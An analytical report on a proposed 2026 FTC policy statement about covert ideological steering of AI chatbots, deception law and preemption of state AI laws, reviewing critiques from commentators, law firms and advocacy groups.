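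On free speech, Ludwig quotes John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a nonpartisan group. Coleman considers designing an AI system a form of editing that the First Amendment protects. He objects that the FTC assumes "one 'best output' and one set of user expectations", when people may choose a chatbot much as they choose a newspaper. His argument is useful to the article because it does not depend on Jindia's view of DEI, so a reader who thinks chatbots lean left could still agree with it.

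Ludwig also accuses the FTC of "jawboning", or using public appeals or informal pressure to get private companies to do something the government may have no power to order. He recalls that Republicans accused Biden's officials of violating free speech when they urged social media companies to enforce their own rules against COVID misinformation. The comparison is fair as a test of consistency, but the FTC has acted more openly by publishing its theory and inviting objections. A company could contest that theory in court, but the cost of litigation creates pressure to comply. It might prefer to adjust its chatbot rather than spend years on a case it would probably win.

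Ludwig's weakest passage is about Colorado. Drawing on the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital-rights group, he describes the proposal as an attempt to undermine the states, where legislators had introduced roughly 1,500 AI consumer-protection bills in 2026. He writes that Colorado's new law requires companies to be transparent about the data behind their decisions, and that companies that comply "could be targeted for deceptive advertising". But a company that only gave the notices Colorado requires would be informing people about its system, not steering it, and would have done nothing that the Commission describes as deceptive.

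### Two attacks from Techdirt

Techdirt, a technology-policy blog, published two opinion articles against the proposal in the last ten days of July. Keith Fentonmiller, a former FTC lawyer, wrote the first, *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026). He compares the proposal with the FTC's attempt in 1978 to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children. The *Washington Post* complained then that the plan would make the agency a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the FTC's powers.

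Fentonmiller argues that the FTC is looking for a problem, because it has not identified "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". He also thinks that conservatives should worry. If a promise of accuracy combined with undisclosed editorial judgment is deceptive, he reasons, Newsmax, Breitbart and One America News could be in trouble, along with the *New York Times*. Newsmax offers viewers "real news", Breitbart's guidelines promise to report the truth "accurately and fairly", and One America News calls itself a credible source.

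The FTC faced a similar question in 2004, when it declined to challenge the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced", as Fentonmiller's Techdirt article recounts. Timothy Muris, then its chairman, explained that the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself, a task the First Amendment leaves to "the American people, not a government agency". This is the article's best argument, because a Republican chairman refused critics of a conservative broadcaster the kind of help the FTC now proposes to give critics of chatbots. The Commission could answer that viewers know a news channel has editors, while people may not realise that a chatbot's developer has made similar choices, but it would still have to prove that consumers think this way.

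Fentonmiller's other example is Truthly, a chatbot that advertises its Catholic outlook and also promises to tell "the truth". He suggests that users might struggle to reconcile the two messages. If so, the disclosure would fail, and a religious chatbot could be liable for giving religious answers. The risk looks small, because the Commission's test depends on what reasonable users expect, and people who choose a Catholic chatbot for its Catholicism presumably expect Catholic answers.

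Mike Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, calls the proposal an "unconstitutional sham" in *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke*, published on 28 July 2026. He says it would let the FTC punish AI companies for "woke" answers. He also mentions a satirical letter in which a former FTC lawyer asked the agency for a quarterly "schedule of values", so that companies would know which ideologies to support.

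Masnick makes two mistakes. He writes that deception requires a false representation, but an omission or a misleading practice can be enough. He also says that the Commission has "no evidence at all" for what consumers expect, but it cites the companies' marketing and Anthropic's figure on how rarely users check answers. That evidence is weak, since people can accept an answer without checking it and still have no particular belief about the developer's politics.

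### Three versions of one passage

Critics most readily quote the proposal's "historical injustices" example. The Commission describes "training a model surreptitiously to produce ideologically motivated distortions", for instance to correct "what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". The next two sentences of the proposal are about Colorado's old and new laws.

PYMNTS accurately printed the full passage with the sentences about Colorado, so readers can see that the Commission goes straight from the example to discrimination law.

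Truthout gives two versions of the FTC's example. The line below the headline says the FTC is "moving to censor AI models trained to recognize historical injustices". The Commission wrote "correct", not "recognize", which changes the meaning. A chatbot that explains how slavery worked in the United States recognises a historical injustice without distorting anything, so the FTC's example does not cover it. The line also omits the Commission's word "surreptitiously". Further down, Ludwig quotes the passage correctly except that he omits the same word, though he explains elsewhere that a clear disclaimer could protect a company.

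No conservative outlet's version has turned up, so the nearest comparison from the right is the comment by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). In the lines that CyberScoop quotes, ICLE singles out the phrase "ideologically motivated distortions" and does not mention history or race. It infers that the FTC's concerns extend beyond false marketing to speech that may have the strongest constitutional protection. That inference fits the proposal's text, because the example is about the content of an answer. But the quoted lines also omit the secrecy, which the Commission relies on to connect the answer with deceptive marketing.

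The law firm BCLP mistakenly extends the inner quotation marks to include "in the facts", but the Commission put them only around "historical injustices".

The original phrase is obscure, since it is unclear how an injustice can be *in* a fact. The sentences about Colorado suggest one meaning. A lending model might learn from old records, made when banks turned away Black applicants who could have repaid. A developer who adjusts the model to compensate might say that the records were wrong about those applicants, while the Commission might say that the developer had distorted the facts for ideological reasons. Jindia reads the phrase as referring to the teaching of history. The Commission's wording is loose enough to allow that, but its next sentences are about jobs, loans and similar decisions.

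### Would the FTC punish "woke" answers?

Taken literally, Masnick's claim is wrong, because disclosure would protect the maker of an openly progressive chatbot. A company that secretly trained its chatbot to favour conservative positions would be just as exposed as one that did the same for progressive positions. A chatbot that leaned left only because of its training text, without any decision by its developer, would not fit the Commission's definition of steering.

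Masnick quotes the paragraph that contains the disclosure option and dismisses the whole argument as "shadow puppetry". His main claim is a prediction about how Ferguson would use the policy, which he supports with Ferguson's record. In June, Techdirt reported that the FTC had sued a transgender health nonprofit one month after a federal court said its investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. Reuters also mentioned this case.

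The FTC's examples give the prediction some support. Johnson found that more than half a dozen footnotes mention Anthropic, many as examples of the bias the FTC wants to eliminate. But CyberScoop reports that the draft does not discuss Musk's changes to Grok, although Musk has publicly admitted intervening when the chatbot's responses upset him. The draft mentions Grok only in a footnote about its advertising.

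Grok fits the Commission's theory better than most of the Commission's hypothetical examples. Its maker advertised it as truth-seeking, and Musk, its owner, then adjusted it to suit his own opinions on subjects such as race relations in South Africa. Musk could reply that he did this openly, but posts on his social media account would hardly meet the Commission's standard for disclosure. An agency equally concerned about steering in every direction would have had good reason to include this case.

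The standard leaves the FTC plenty of room to enforce the policy selectively, though leaving out Grok does not prove that it would. Officials would decide what users reasonably expect and how prominent a notice must be, and a company would struggle to show that they had been stricter with it than with a rival.

### What these articles can show about political opinion

None of these outlets reported a poll on the proposal, so the coverage cannot show how many Republicans or Democrats support it. Editors choose stories that suit their readers, and reporters tend to call people who have already taken a public position. Jindia's group and FIRE had both filed comments with the FTC before Ludwig quoted them, and Kenney had done the same before he spoke to Stateline.

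The articles are also not fully independent. PYMNTS took its information about Anthropic and OpenAI from Reuters, and Ludwig drew on statements that advocacy groups had issued in the preceding days. A count of hostile articles would therefore include some opponents more than once.

Supporters may be harder to find because they can let the agency proceed without speaking up, whereas opponents need publicity to stop the proposal. The lack of conservative articles in July and August could mean that conservatives approved of the proposal, were indifferent to it or had not noticed it.

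Cato and R Street opposed the proposal, so the right did not all support it, and America First Legal's comment shows that the right did not all oppose it either. A few articles can establish that much, but they can't show how common each view is among conservatives. Most voters have probably never heard of the proposal.

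## Kevin Moriarty's critique and other legal analysis

Moriarty, who advised Lina Khan when she chaired the FTC, criticized the July proposal in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on 23 July 2026. The title refers to the proposal's treatment of preemption. Trump had asked for an argument that federal law displaces state AI laws, and Moriarty thinks the Commission barely made one. He finds the proposal "fairly aggressive" on deception. In his view, the administration wanted to free AI companies from regulation but has given the FTC more ways to sue them.

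Several other lawyers share his doubts about preemption, though they disagree about how new the deception theory is.

### Claims about a model and claims by a model

Moriarty thinks the draft's rhetoric suggests that the FTC will sue whenever a chatbot produces liberal answers. But the legal analysis covers only what a company claims about its model. If a chatbot tells a student that the New Deal ended the Depression, the FTC cannot sue just because its commissioners disagree. It could sue if the company had promised a chatbot with no political agenda and then instructed the model to follow one.

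Moriarty calls this much "anodyne". Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) similarly describes the Commission as applying a "well-established" test to modern technology.

Including implied claims makes the theory much broader. In a passage that TechFreedom quotes, the Commission refers to AI companies' "explicit and implicit claims of accuracy and neutrality". Moriarty takes this to mean that every AI model comes with an implied promise not to lean left, although the Commission's wording would also cover leaning right. A company could therefore break this promise without ever having mentioned politics.

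Steptoe calls the result a "significant new theory" that extends deception law to the design of models, which is compatible with Moriarty's reading. The FTC would still have to identify a promise, but if every AI product carries the same promise, the argument in court would mostly be about how the developer built the model.

### Four versions of one chatbot

Suppose a company tunes a chatbot toward equity. When an employer asks it to rank job applicants, the chatbot moves some weaker candidates up to make the shortlist more even between groups. The company may or may not advertise the chatbot as neutral, and it may or may not tell users about the adjustment. The July proposal would treat the four combinations as follows.

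| | No disclosure | Clear and lasting disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Company claims neutrality** | Deceptive, because the claim is false | Not deceptive if the notice really changes what users believe, but risky because it contradicts the advertising |
| **Company makes no such claim** | Deceptive, because the product implies a promise of accuracy and neutrality | Not deceptive |

Ordinary deception law already covers a company that claims neutrality and hides the adjustment. A company that discloses the adjustment would be safer if it also dropped the claim. The dispute is about a company that makes no claim and doesn't disclose the adjustment. If a court rejected the implied promise, this company would not have deceived anyone under Section 5, and the other three results would stay the same.

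All of this assumes that the tuning makes the ranking less accurate. The law firm ZwillGen argues that reducing bias often makes systems more accurate. Early facial recognition systems were trained mostly on white male faces and worked badly on women and on people with darker skin. Developers improved the systems by correcting this imbalance, so they did not produce a "worse output" for the sake of another goal. Hiring is harder to judge because an employer's old records may understate some applicants' ability, and nobody has a true ranking to compare with the chatbot's.

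ZwillGen also doubts that a "best" answer usually exists. The firm asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein and the other two added Henry Ford, but none of these lists is wrong. A model also has no neutral default state for its developer to distort. Before further training, it reproduces the patterns of a large and contradictory body of text, and developers have to work to make it reliable. They also choose how readily it should guess when uncertain, so some hallucinations depend on design decisions too.

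The Commission has a partial answer to ZwillGen's objection, because its test depends on whether a developer intended to make the output worse. If internal emails showed that a company preferred Einstein on the evidence but told the model to replace him for political reasons, the FTC would not need an official list of influential Americans. But most design decisions don't leave emails like that. The FTC would then have to argue about which answer was better, and the objection would apply.

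ZwillGen would prefer that the FTC rely on substantiation, the existing requirement that companies have evidence for their claims. xAI would then need evidence to support its description of Grok as "truth-seeking", while a company that promised nothing about neutrality would not need evidence of it.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) expects industry to complain that the Commission has not clearly defined "accuracy", "objectivity" or "best output". It also says that a business that fine-tunes another company's leading model for its customers could face an FTC inquiry even though it cannot control many of the model's features.

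### What the FTC decided about tractors

Moriarty's main precedent against the implied promise is *International Harvester*, which the FTC (1984) itself decided. The company made tractors whose fuel could erupt from the tank if a driver opened the cap while the engine was hot. The Commission knew of twelve accidents with injuries among about 1.3 million tractors over more than 40 years. At least one person died and eleven others suffered burns. The Commission rejected the charge of deception but found that the company's failure to warn drivers adequately was unfair.

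In explaining why, the Commission discussed what it called a pure omission. This occurs when a seller says nothing about a subject "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to his silence". The Commission declined to treat pure omissions as deceptive for two reasons:

- Customers can be mistaken about almost anything, and sellers cannot correct every mistake. Some shoppers might care about the sodium in canned beans, others about the canner's policy on trade with Chile. An advertisement that covered every such concern would have room for little else.
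- A seller's silence is not usually deliberate, so the Commission could not assume that forcing the seller to speak would do more good than harm. It would have to compare the costs and benefits, which it does under the unfairness test but not under the deception test.

Moriarty argues that the July proposal revives a theory close to the one the Commission rejected. He suspects that Ferguson avoided an unfairness argument because Ferguson distrusts claims about injuries that nobody can measure. The harm from a slanted answer about history, for example, is hard to quantify.

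The decision supports Moriarty less than his article suggests. The Commission accepted in 1984 that offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose. The deception charge failed because accidents were so rare that the tractors were fit for normal use. The Commission also cited earlier cases in which silence could be deceptive, including one from 1953 about selling an abridged book without clearly telling readers it was abridged. A chatbot that secretly alters part of an answer is more like that book than the tractor.

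The Commission's point about deliberate silence also helps the FTC. Steering is deliberate by definition, and so is a developer's choice to hide it. A company that advertises a "truth-seeking" chatbot also has not been silent.

But the FTC would still have trouble with a company that made no such claim. In 1984, the Commission said it should be relatively cautious about what an implied promise of fitness requires sellers to disclose. A chatbot that slants its answers on a few political subjects may write code, plan meals and explain tax forms well, so it could be as fit for its ordinary purpose as the tractors were. The FTC would need to show that buyers consider political neutrality part of what they are getting.

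A footnote in the decision is also relevant to the fear of selective enforcement. In it, the Commission refused to adopt an overbroad rule and rely on its discretion not to bring unreasonable cases. It reasoned that this would give later commissioners no guidance, and that sellers could not predict which omissions would get them into trouble, which is much the same problem a company reading the July proposal has.

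### Privacy, advertising and data security

If users' unstated expectations can create a promise about ideology, they can create other promises as well. Moriarty suggests that users might reasonably expect a company to:

- use their personal information only for the purpose for which they supplied it;
- recommend products in their interest, rather than in the interest of paying advertisers;
- keep their data reasonably secure;
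- train its model only on data that it obtained lawfully.

Under the Commission's reasoning, a company that did otherwise would have to clearly tell its users. Moriarty doesn't expect the current FTC to be tough on AI companies, but he thinks it has written a "road map" for a later FTC. He made that prediction two months before an FTC investigation of AI companies became public.

Some of these examples don't depend on the new theory. Andy Jung, a lawyer who signed TechFreedom's March letter, criticizes the FTC's project but agrees that hiding advertisements inside a chatbot's answers would be deceptive. In *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, Jung (2026) contrasts such advertising with answers on political subjects, which he considers closer to publishing than to commerce and therefore outside the FTC's authority.

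The training data example is the weakest. Many users may never have thought about where the data came from, and its origin is more like the canner's trade policy than a missing chapter in a book. The FTC would have to show that users had this expectation about the data and that it affected their choice of chatbot.

### Ferguson and the Snapchat chatbot

Moriarty also thinks the proposal is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's earlier position on My AI, the chatbot in Snap's Snapchat app. In January 2025, days before Ferguson became chairman, the FTC referred a complaint against Snap over the chatbot to the Justice Department. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) mentioned alleged "risks and harms to young users", but the agency did not publish the complaint.

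*Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) said that the complaint misread Section 5 and was "in direct conflict with the guarantees of the First Amendment". Ferguson promised a fuller explanation if the Justice Department filed the complaint.

Because the complaint is secret, Moriarty looks to lawsuits that Utah, Texas and Arkansas brought against Snap at about the same time. The states accused Snap of presenting My AI as safe for teenagers when it would explain, among other things, how to hide alcohol from a parent. If the FTC's complaint was similar, Ferguson opposed a simple case about a false safety claim and later proposed a much more ambitious theory about ideology. Moriarty infers that Ferguson seems more eager to act against progressive chatbots than against chatbots that harm children.

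Moriarty acknowledges that he hasn't seen the document this inference depends on. In its public statement, the FTC mentions harm, not false advertising, so the complaint may have relied partly or wholly on unfairness. Ferguson could, without contradicting himself, oppose holding Snap responsible for its chatbot's output and still want companies to keep the promises in their advertising. Moriarty uses the same distinction between a model's output and claims about the model to explain the July proposal.

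Ferguson's FTC has also shown some interest in children's safety. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the agency ordered seven chatbot companies to provide information about their safety practices, a much milder step than suing them.

Moriarty calls Ferguson's statement a dissent, but Ferguson did not vote on the complaint. According to MediaPost's *Snap's My AI Poses Risk To Young Users, FTC Alleges*, the three Democratic commissioners approved the referral and the two Republicans did not attend the meeting. Ferguson called it a "farcical closed meeting".

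### Impossibility and obstacle preemption

Federal law can displace state law expressly or by implication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains. The FTC Act has no express preemption clause, and Congress did not take over the whole field of consumer protection, since every state has its own laws on the subject. Jung concludes that this leaves only conflict preemption, which takes two forms.

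*Impossibility preemption* applies when nobody could obey both a federal law and a state law. If a federal agency banned a warning label and a state required it, a manufacturer would have to break one of the laws. *Obstacle preemption* applies when a company could obey both laws but the state law would frustrate what Congress meant to achieve.

The Commission weakened its case for both kinds of conflict by allowing disclosure. Suppose a developer adjusts a lending model because it fears liability in Colorado, and clearly tells the bank. The developer has dealt with the state's concern without deceiving its customer, so it can obey both laws. It has not frustrated Section 5 either, because that section is meant to prevent deception. A real conflict would need a state law that required a company to lie or forbade it to disclose the adjustment. In February, Jung wrote that no state law then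 in effect required companies to build ideological bias into their models.

Arnold & Porter suggests how the FTC might still argue for obstacle preemption. State laws could make hidden distortion more likely by pushing developers to change their models in ways that are hard to disclose fully. A developer might make hundreds of small adjustments, too many to explain to a loan officer in a short notice. It might also prefer not to disclose that it adjusts scores by group, because applicants who lost out could sue.

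This argument would require a court to displace a state law because some companies might respond to it by deceiving their customers. Many laws create a temptation to deceive. Income tax, for example, gives people a reason to lie about what they earn, but it does not conflict with the law against fraud. The stronger version of the argument is that honest disclosure is impractical, but the FTC would need evidence of that from real products.

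Moriarty also thinks the Commission chose a doctrine in decline. The Commission cites *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about natural gas companies, which he says later decisions have narrowed considerably. He adds that at least one conservative justice wants to abandon the search for Congress's broad "purposes and objectives". He is almost certainly referring to Clarence Thomas. In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* in 2019, a mining company argued that federal nuclear law displaced Virginia's ban on uranium mining. Thomas and two other conservative justices expressed similar scepticism in that case, and Neil Gorsuch wrote for the three that a sound analysis "cannot be as simplistic as that".

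### Ferguson's earlier arguments for the states

Before he joined the FTC, Ferguson was Virginia's solicitor general, the lawyer who handles the state's most important appeals. Moriarty reports that Ferguson called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" while in that job.

In 2023, Ferguson signed a brief for the Commonwealth of Virginia (2023) and 22 other states in a case about Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug. Patients said the manufacturer should have warned them about an unusual type of thigh fracture. The manufacturer replied that it could not have complied with state law because federal regulators would have rejected the warning. Ferguson sided with the patients and warned the court about "creeping federal preemption".

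Colorado, one of the states that joined the brief, could now use several of its arguments against the FTC:

- The federal drug statute had no express preemption clause for prescription drugs, which the brief treated as "powerful evidence" that Congress did not want federal regulators to be the only source of protection. The FTC Act has no such clause either.
- A manufacturer can usually strengthen a warning without asking permission first, so it can normally obey both state and federal law. An AI company can add a notice to its chatbot just as freely.
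- A "hypothetical or potential conflict" is not enough to displace a state law. The Commission's worry about what developers might do under pressure from Colorado is hypothetical so far.

The brief does not prove what Ferguson personally believes, because a solicitor general argues for a client. It also focuses on impossibility preemption, whereas Moriarty thinks the July proposal relies on obstacle preemption. But its general argument, that courts should rarely let federal law displace state consumer protection by implication, applies to both kinds.

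### The passive voice and Colorado's revised law

Moriarty thinks Ferguson was torn between his own legal views and his loyalty to Trump, and that the wording of the draft shows it. In the draft's key sentence, state law "is impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with federal regulation. Moriarty objects to the passive voice because it lets the Commission avoid saying that the FTC Act preempts anything. He also points to the words "to the extent", which let the Commission avoid saying that any state law conflicts.

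The passive voice is weak evidence, since lawyers routinely use it when writing about preemption. The words "to the extent" matter more, because the sentence would be true even if no state law conflicted with the FTC Act. The Commission uses an active verb in the "obviously conflicts" sentence, which Reed Smith also quotes. But that sentence covers only laws that require deception, and the Commission does not say that Colorado has passed one.

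The FTC went further in its press release. It wrote that Colorado's law "appears to coerce" companies into altering their models' output, then applied the phrase "impliedly preempted" to "such a law". Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor similarly reads the draft as singling out Colorado and concluding that a law of this kind is preempted where it conflicts with Section 5. Moriarty is right that the Commission never quite commits itself on Colorado's law, but it clearly wanted people to think of Colorado.

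Moriarty mentions that Colorado replaced its law and made existing civil-rights law the standard for judging AI systems, but he doesn't test the preemption argument against the revised law. He asks only whether companies could have complied with the original law without deceiving anyone. Arnold & Porter identifies the revised law as the FTC's "central example" of a state law that Section 5 might displace.

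Moriarty's argument still holds under the revised law because a developer can tell its customers about an adjustment under either version. The revision may even strengthen the argument. By making civil-rights law the standard, it also creates a difficulty for the FTC that Moriarty does not mention. Federal civil-rights law can put some of the same pressure on developers, and as ZwillGen points out, the FTC cannot remove that pressure by reinterpreting what consumers expect. Section 5 can displace a state law but not another act of Congress. If Congress itself gave developers reasons to worry about discriminatory results, it is difficult to argue that Colorado frustrates Congress's purposes by doing the same.

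### Whether a formal rule would do better

Jung thinks a policy statement could not preempt state law even with better arguments. Congress deliberately wrote Section 5 in general terms, so it gives courts few specific requirements to compare with a state law. He argues that the FTC would need a formal rule, which would require showing that the deceptive practice is widespread.

The FTC has successfully overridden state law before. Zweifel-Keegan describes its Credit Practices Rule of the 1980s, which banned certain aggressive debt-collection tactics. Creditors sued because some state laws explicitly allowed those tactics. A federal appeals court upheld the rule, partly because the FTC had written it to override state law only where the two directly conflicted. Trump's order, however, asked the FTC for a policy statement, not a rule.

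Jung goes slightly too far in saying that the FTC needs a rule. A federal statute can displace a directly contrary state law without one, and he accepts that, in theory, a state law requiring deception would conflict with Section 5. TechFreedom's March letter (2026) describes the traditional standard, under which state laws on deceptive practices remain valid unless they and the federal law "cannot stand" together. A rule would still be useful because it would require the FTC to identify the conflict precisely, which the agency has not done for Colorado.

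The legal news service MLex reported that some supporters of preemption questioned whether the FTC's approach would work, while others worried that the government's strategy could violate free speech.

The immediate question for companies is how detailed a notice like the one Steptoe suggests would have to be. Arnold & Porter is unsure whether a company could simply say that its outputs are designed to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law. If the FTC accepted that statement, companies could easily satisfy both the federal and state governments, and the preemption argument would largely disappear. If the FTC demanded a detailed account of every adjustment, honest disclosure might become impractical, and the agency would have a better case that the state law was an obstacle, although its own demand would have created much of that obstacle.

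## Comments from conservative, free-market and free-speech groups

Most of the free-market groups whose comments are public share the FTC's dislike of state AI laws, but few of them want it to enforce the July proposal as written. They fear that federal officials would judge AI answers, just as they accuse state officials of doing. One conservative group, America First Legal, asked the FTC to adopt the proposal unchanged, and a few others supported parts of it.

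### Supporters

America First Legal bases its argument on advertising. According to CyberScoop, its lawyer Emily Percival wrote that AI companies' advertising would not lead a reasonable consumer to expect "overwhelmingly liberal positions" or a model that would "prefer to annihilate the earth rather than utter a slur". She seems to be alluding to puzzles in which people ask a chatbot whether it would say an offensive word to prevent a catastrophe. Choosing the catastrophe would be absurd, but the FTC would still have to show that the developer had secretly steered the chatbot towards an ideological aim. A crude filter against slurs could produce the same answer by accident.

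This is the only comment found that endorses the whole proposal without asking for changes, though the FTC received more than 300, so there may be others. No comment from a major AI company was found. The only Republican official found to have commented is Representative Michael Lawler, who joined a Democrat in asking the FTC to protect companies' efforts to prevent discrimination.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank, also wants the FTC to apply Section 5 to AI. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls the draft "an important step" but says it overlooks propaganda from foreign governments. China, Russia, Iran and others publish large amounts of free material online. AI developers may collect it for training, and chatbots may find it when they search the web. Researchers call the deliberate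 version of this "model grooming". FDD cites its own study, which found that American models rely too heavily on state-aligned media when answering questions about international conflicts.

FDD made three requests:

- The FTC should say that hidden foreign influence on a model's answers can be a material omission under Section 5.
- It should treat a developer's records of its data sources as support for its claims of accuracy.
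- It should say that companies must tell users when an answer relies heavily on material from a hostile government.

These requests don't fit the FTC's theory very well. The July proposal is about developers who deliberately steer a model and hide that they did. A developer whose training data includes Russian state media has usually done neither, so the problem is closer to the hallucinations that the Commission excludes. FDD compares its third request to the rule that people who endorse a product must reveal hidden connections to the seller. But unlike an influencer, who knows who paid for a post, a developer often can't trace an answer to particular training documents. The request is more practical when a chatbot searches the web and records which pages it used.

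Leah Siskind, the FDD fellow who studies this propaganda, was much less complimentary about the draft when she spoke to CyberScoop. She said the FTC seemed mainly interested in a power struggle with the states and "petty squabbles about which AI model is more woke than the other". She also accused the agency of stretching Section 5 "well beyond its traditional role", although FDD's own requests would stretch that section further.

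### Support with conditions

The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT) represents small software and device companies. ACT (2026) supports enforcement against a developer who secretly makes a product less accurate than customers have reason to expect. It wants the FTC to prove each case with specific evidence and to publish examples of conduct that is safe. It proposed three:

- A developer clearly tells users, at or near the point of use, that its system blocks some content for safety, security or legal reasons.
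- A company openly designs a system for a particular purpose, such as giving short answers or talking to children.
- A company accurately describes its own product, which runs on another company's model, and that model has hidden features the first company doesn't control.

The third example matters a great deal to small firms. A company that sells a tax app built on another company's model controls its own advertising but may know little about how the supplier trained the model.

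ACT agrees with the FTC that covert steering differs from legitimate design, but it counts compliance with applicable law as legitimate design. The FTC's main example of possible deception, by contrast, is a developer who changes a model's output because of Colorado's law. Disclosure would satisfy both ACT and the FTC. ACT takes no position on whether federal law preempts state AI laws.

Sayyed, the former FTC policy director, wrote in a personal capacity, and his main complaint is about proof. He does think the Commission has identified a "genuine consumer protection concern", because people who rely on AI for important decisions should know if its maker designed it to pursue some other aim. He also accepts that AI companies are not exempt from Section 5, that fine print does not cure a prominent false impression, and that hallucinations differ from deliberate steering.

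Under the FTC's 1983 statement on deception, the agency can sometimes find an implied claim just by reading an advertisement. If the claim isn't reasonably clear from the advertisement, the agency needs evidence of how consumers understood it, such as a survey or a copy test (showing people an advertisement and asking what they took it to mean). Sayyed objects that the Commission did neither properly. He says it inferred a single industry-wide promise from several companies' slogans, many of which he considers puffery, the legal term for boasts that ordinary customers don't take literally.

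For its "historical injustices" example, the Commission cites an April 2026 Fox News article about remarks by an Anthropic employee, whom the headline calls the company's "moral compass architect". Sayyed says this one secondhand account is the draft's central factual support for the idea that companies secretly train models to distort facts. He notes that the FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims, and argues that it should hold itself to a similar standard.

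He recommended eight changes:

1. Examine what each company actually claimed, and stop assuming a promise made by the whole industry.
2. Prove what consumers expect, and prove that it matters to them where the law doesn't allow the agency to presume so.
3. Apply the same principle to every undisclosed aim, or give evidence for treating some differently.
4. Limit the theory to claims and omissions that somebody can check objectively.
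5. Delete the preemption argument and say only that obeying a state law is no defence to deception.
6. Keep the exception for hallucinations and extend it to ordinary trade-offs, safety training and refusals that follow a disclosed policy.
7. Recognise that competition discourages deception when a service is cheap, frequently used and easy to compare.
8. State that any future unfairness case would have to pass the full statutory test.

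Sayyed said in a press release from TechFreedom, which also published his comment, that following the 1983 framework "would fix all of it". But his first and fifth changes would remove the two most ambitious parts of the draft, the industry-wide implied promise and the preemption argument. The FTC could still sue over a specific false claim, but it does not need a new policy statement to do that.

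### Groups that distrust both the states and the FTC

ICLE, a free-market research centre, agrees with the Commission that a uniform national policy might work better than a patchwork of state laws, but it asks for "substantial revision" of the proposal. It wants the FTC to explain which practices would be deceptive and which state laws conflict with Section 5. ICLE says it knows of no state AI law that would force a company to violate Section 5.

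ICLE also collected warnings from six AI providers. OpenAI says that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and the terms for Grok tell users not to rely on its answers as truth. ICLE concludes that reasonable consumers have little reason to expect perfect accuracy or complete neutrality.

Warnings about mistakes are good evidence about accuracy but weak evidence about neutrality, because they do not disclose that a developer deliberately slanted the answers. Many of the warnings are also in terms of service, where the Commission says disclosure is not enough. ICLE concedes that such terms cannot always cure a deception.

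The Cato Institute published *Public Comment re* on 4 August. In it, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) agree with the FTC that state laws can interfere with free speech by pressing developers to change what their models say. Their main example is Colorado's SB 26-189. They overstate the case against it by attributing to it delays and a lawsuit that concerned the law it replaced. They also say it would force companies to train models in a particular way, add commentary or withhold answers, although its express duties mostly concern notices, records and human review.

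In a warning about the FTC, the Cato Institute says that "trading many regulators for one does not solve the problem". Americans disagree about immigration, gender, guns and much else, and many would like a chatbot that shares their views. Cato's scholars ask how the agency would measure the slant of an answer, or distinguish a political decision from a mistake. They contrast this with the older cases the Commission cites, in which it could check the facts. One company had no scientific study to support a health claim, another charged customers without their consent, and a third promised no hidden fees and then charged them.

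Cato cites Anthropic's Fable 5 as one example. Cato says that the Trump administration blocked use of the model for security and safety reasons, and that Anthropic then re-released it with stronger filters. The filters send some questions to less capable models, which give less complete answers. Cato thinks this would look deceptive under the FTC's theory. The draft exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity, and Anthropic could tell users about the others, which weakens the example. But a filter on dangerous biology, for instance, might fall outside the exemption, and Anthropic would then need a notice prominent enough to satisfy the FTC.

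Instead of the July proposal, Cato suggests challenging state laws under the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states may burden interstate trade. It also wants the FTC to teach people how to evaluate AI answers, as it already educates them about fraud. This would help users who check facts, but it would do less for those who get an accurate answer that leaves out important facts.

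The R Street Institute is especially worried about state regulation. Purnell and Thierer (2026) write in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* that more than 1,800 AI-related measures are pending in the United States, most of them at the state level. A company can't build fifty versions of a large model, so strict rules in California or New York can become national standards. Purnell and Thierer want the FTC to deal narrowly with state laws that burden interstate commerce, but they don't identify the legal provision the agency would use.

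Their main objection is that the Commission confuses two kinds of ideological constraint. A state interferes with speech when it orders a developer to build an ideology into a model, but a developer that chooses the ideology itself is exercising its own right to speak. Purnell and Thierer compare AI systems to video games, which may promote political values without announcing them before purchase. Reviewers can tell buyers about those values, and researchers can test chatbots for bias.

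The comparison to video games is more useful for constitutional law than for judging what consumers expect. People don't ask a video game whether to refinance a mortgage, so a game's hidden politics are less likely to mislead them about something important. Purnell and Thierer's point about foreign policy is stronger. The Trump administration has condemned European rules on online speech as "foreign censorship", and that complaint would be harder to defend if the government policed the ideology of chatbots at home.

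### Opponents

TechFreedom, which had urged the FTC in March to seek public comment, thanked the agency for doing so but rejected most of the draft. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) asked the Commission to keep to its existing principles on deception. They argued mainly that the FTC has authority over commercial speech, but most of AI systems' answers are not commercial.

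The FTC has recognised this limit in its own rules. In 2023 it said its endorsement guides could not cover people who use fake followers out of vanity. A year later it banned certain kinds of impersonation, but excluded political and other non-commercial speech.

Szóka and colleagues also found that encyclopedias used to make bolder promises than AI companies do. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* offered "scholarly impartiality" without any political or religious bias. The FTC sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales practices, but according to TechFreedom, it has never policed whether an encyclopedia's articles were objective.

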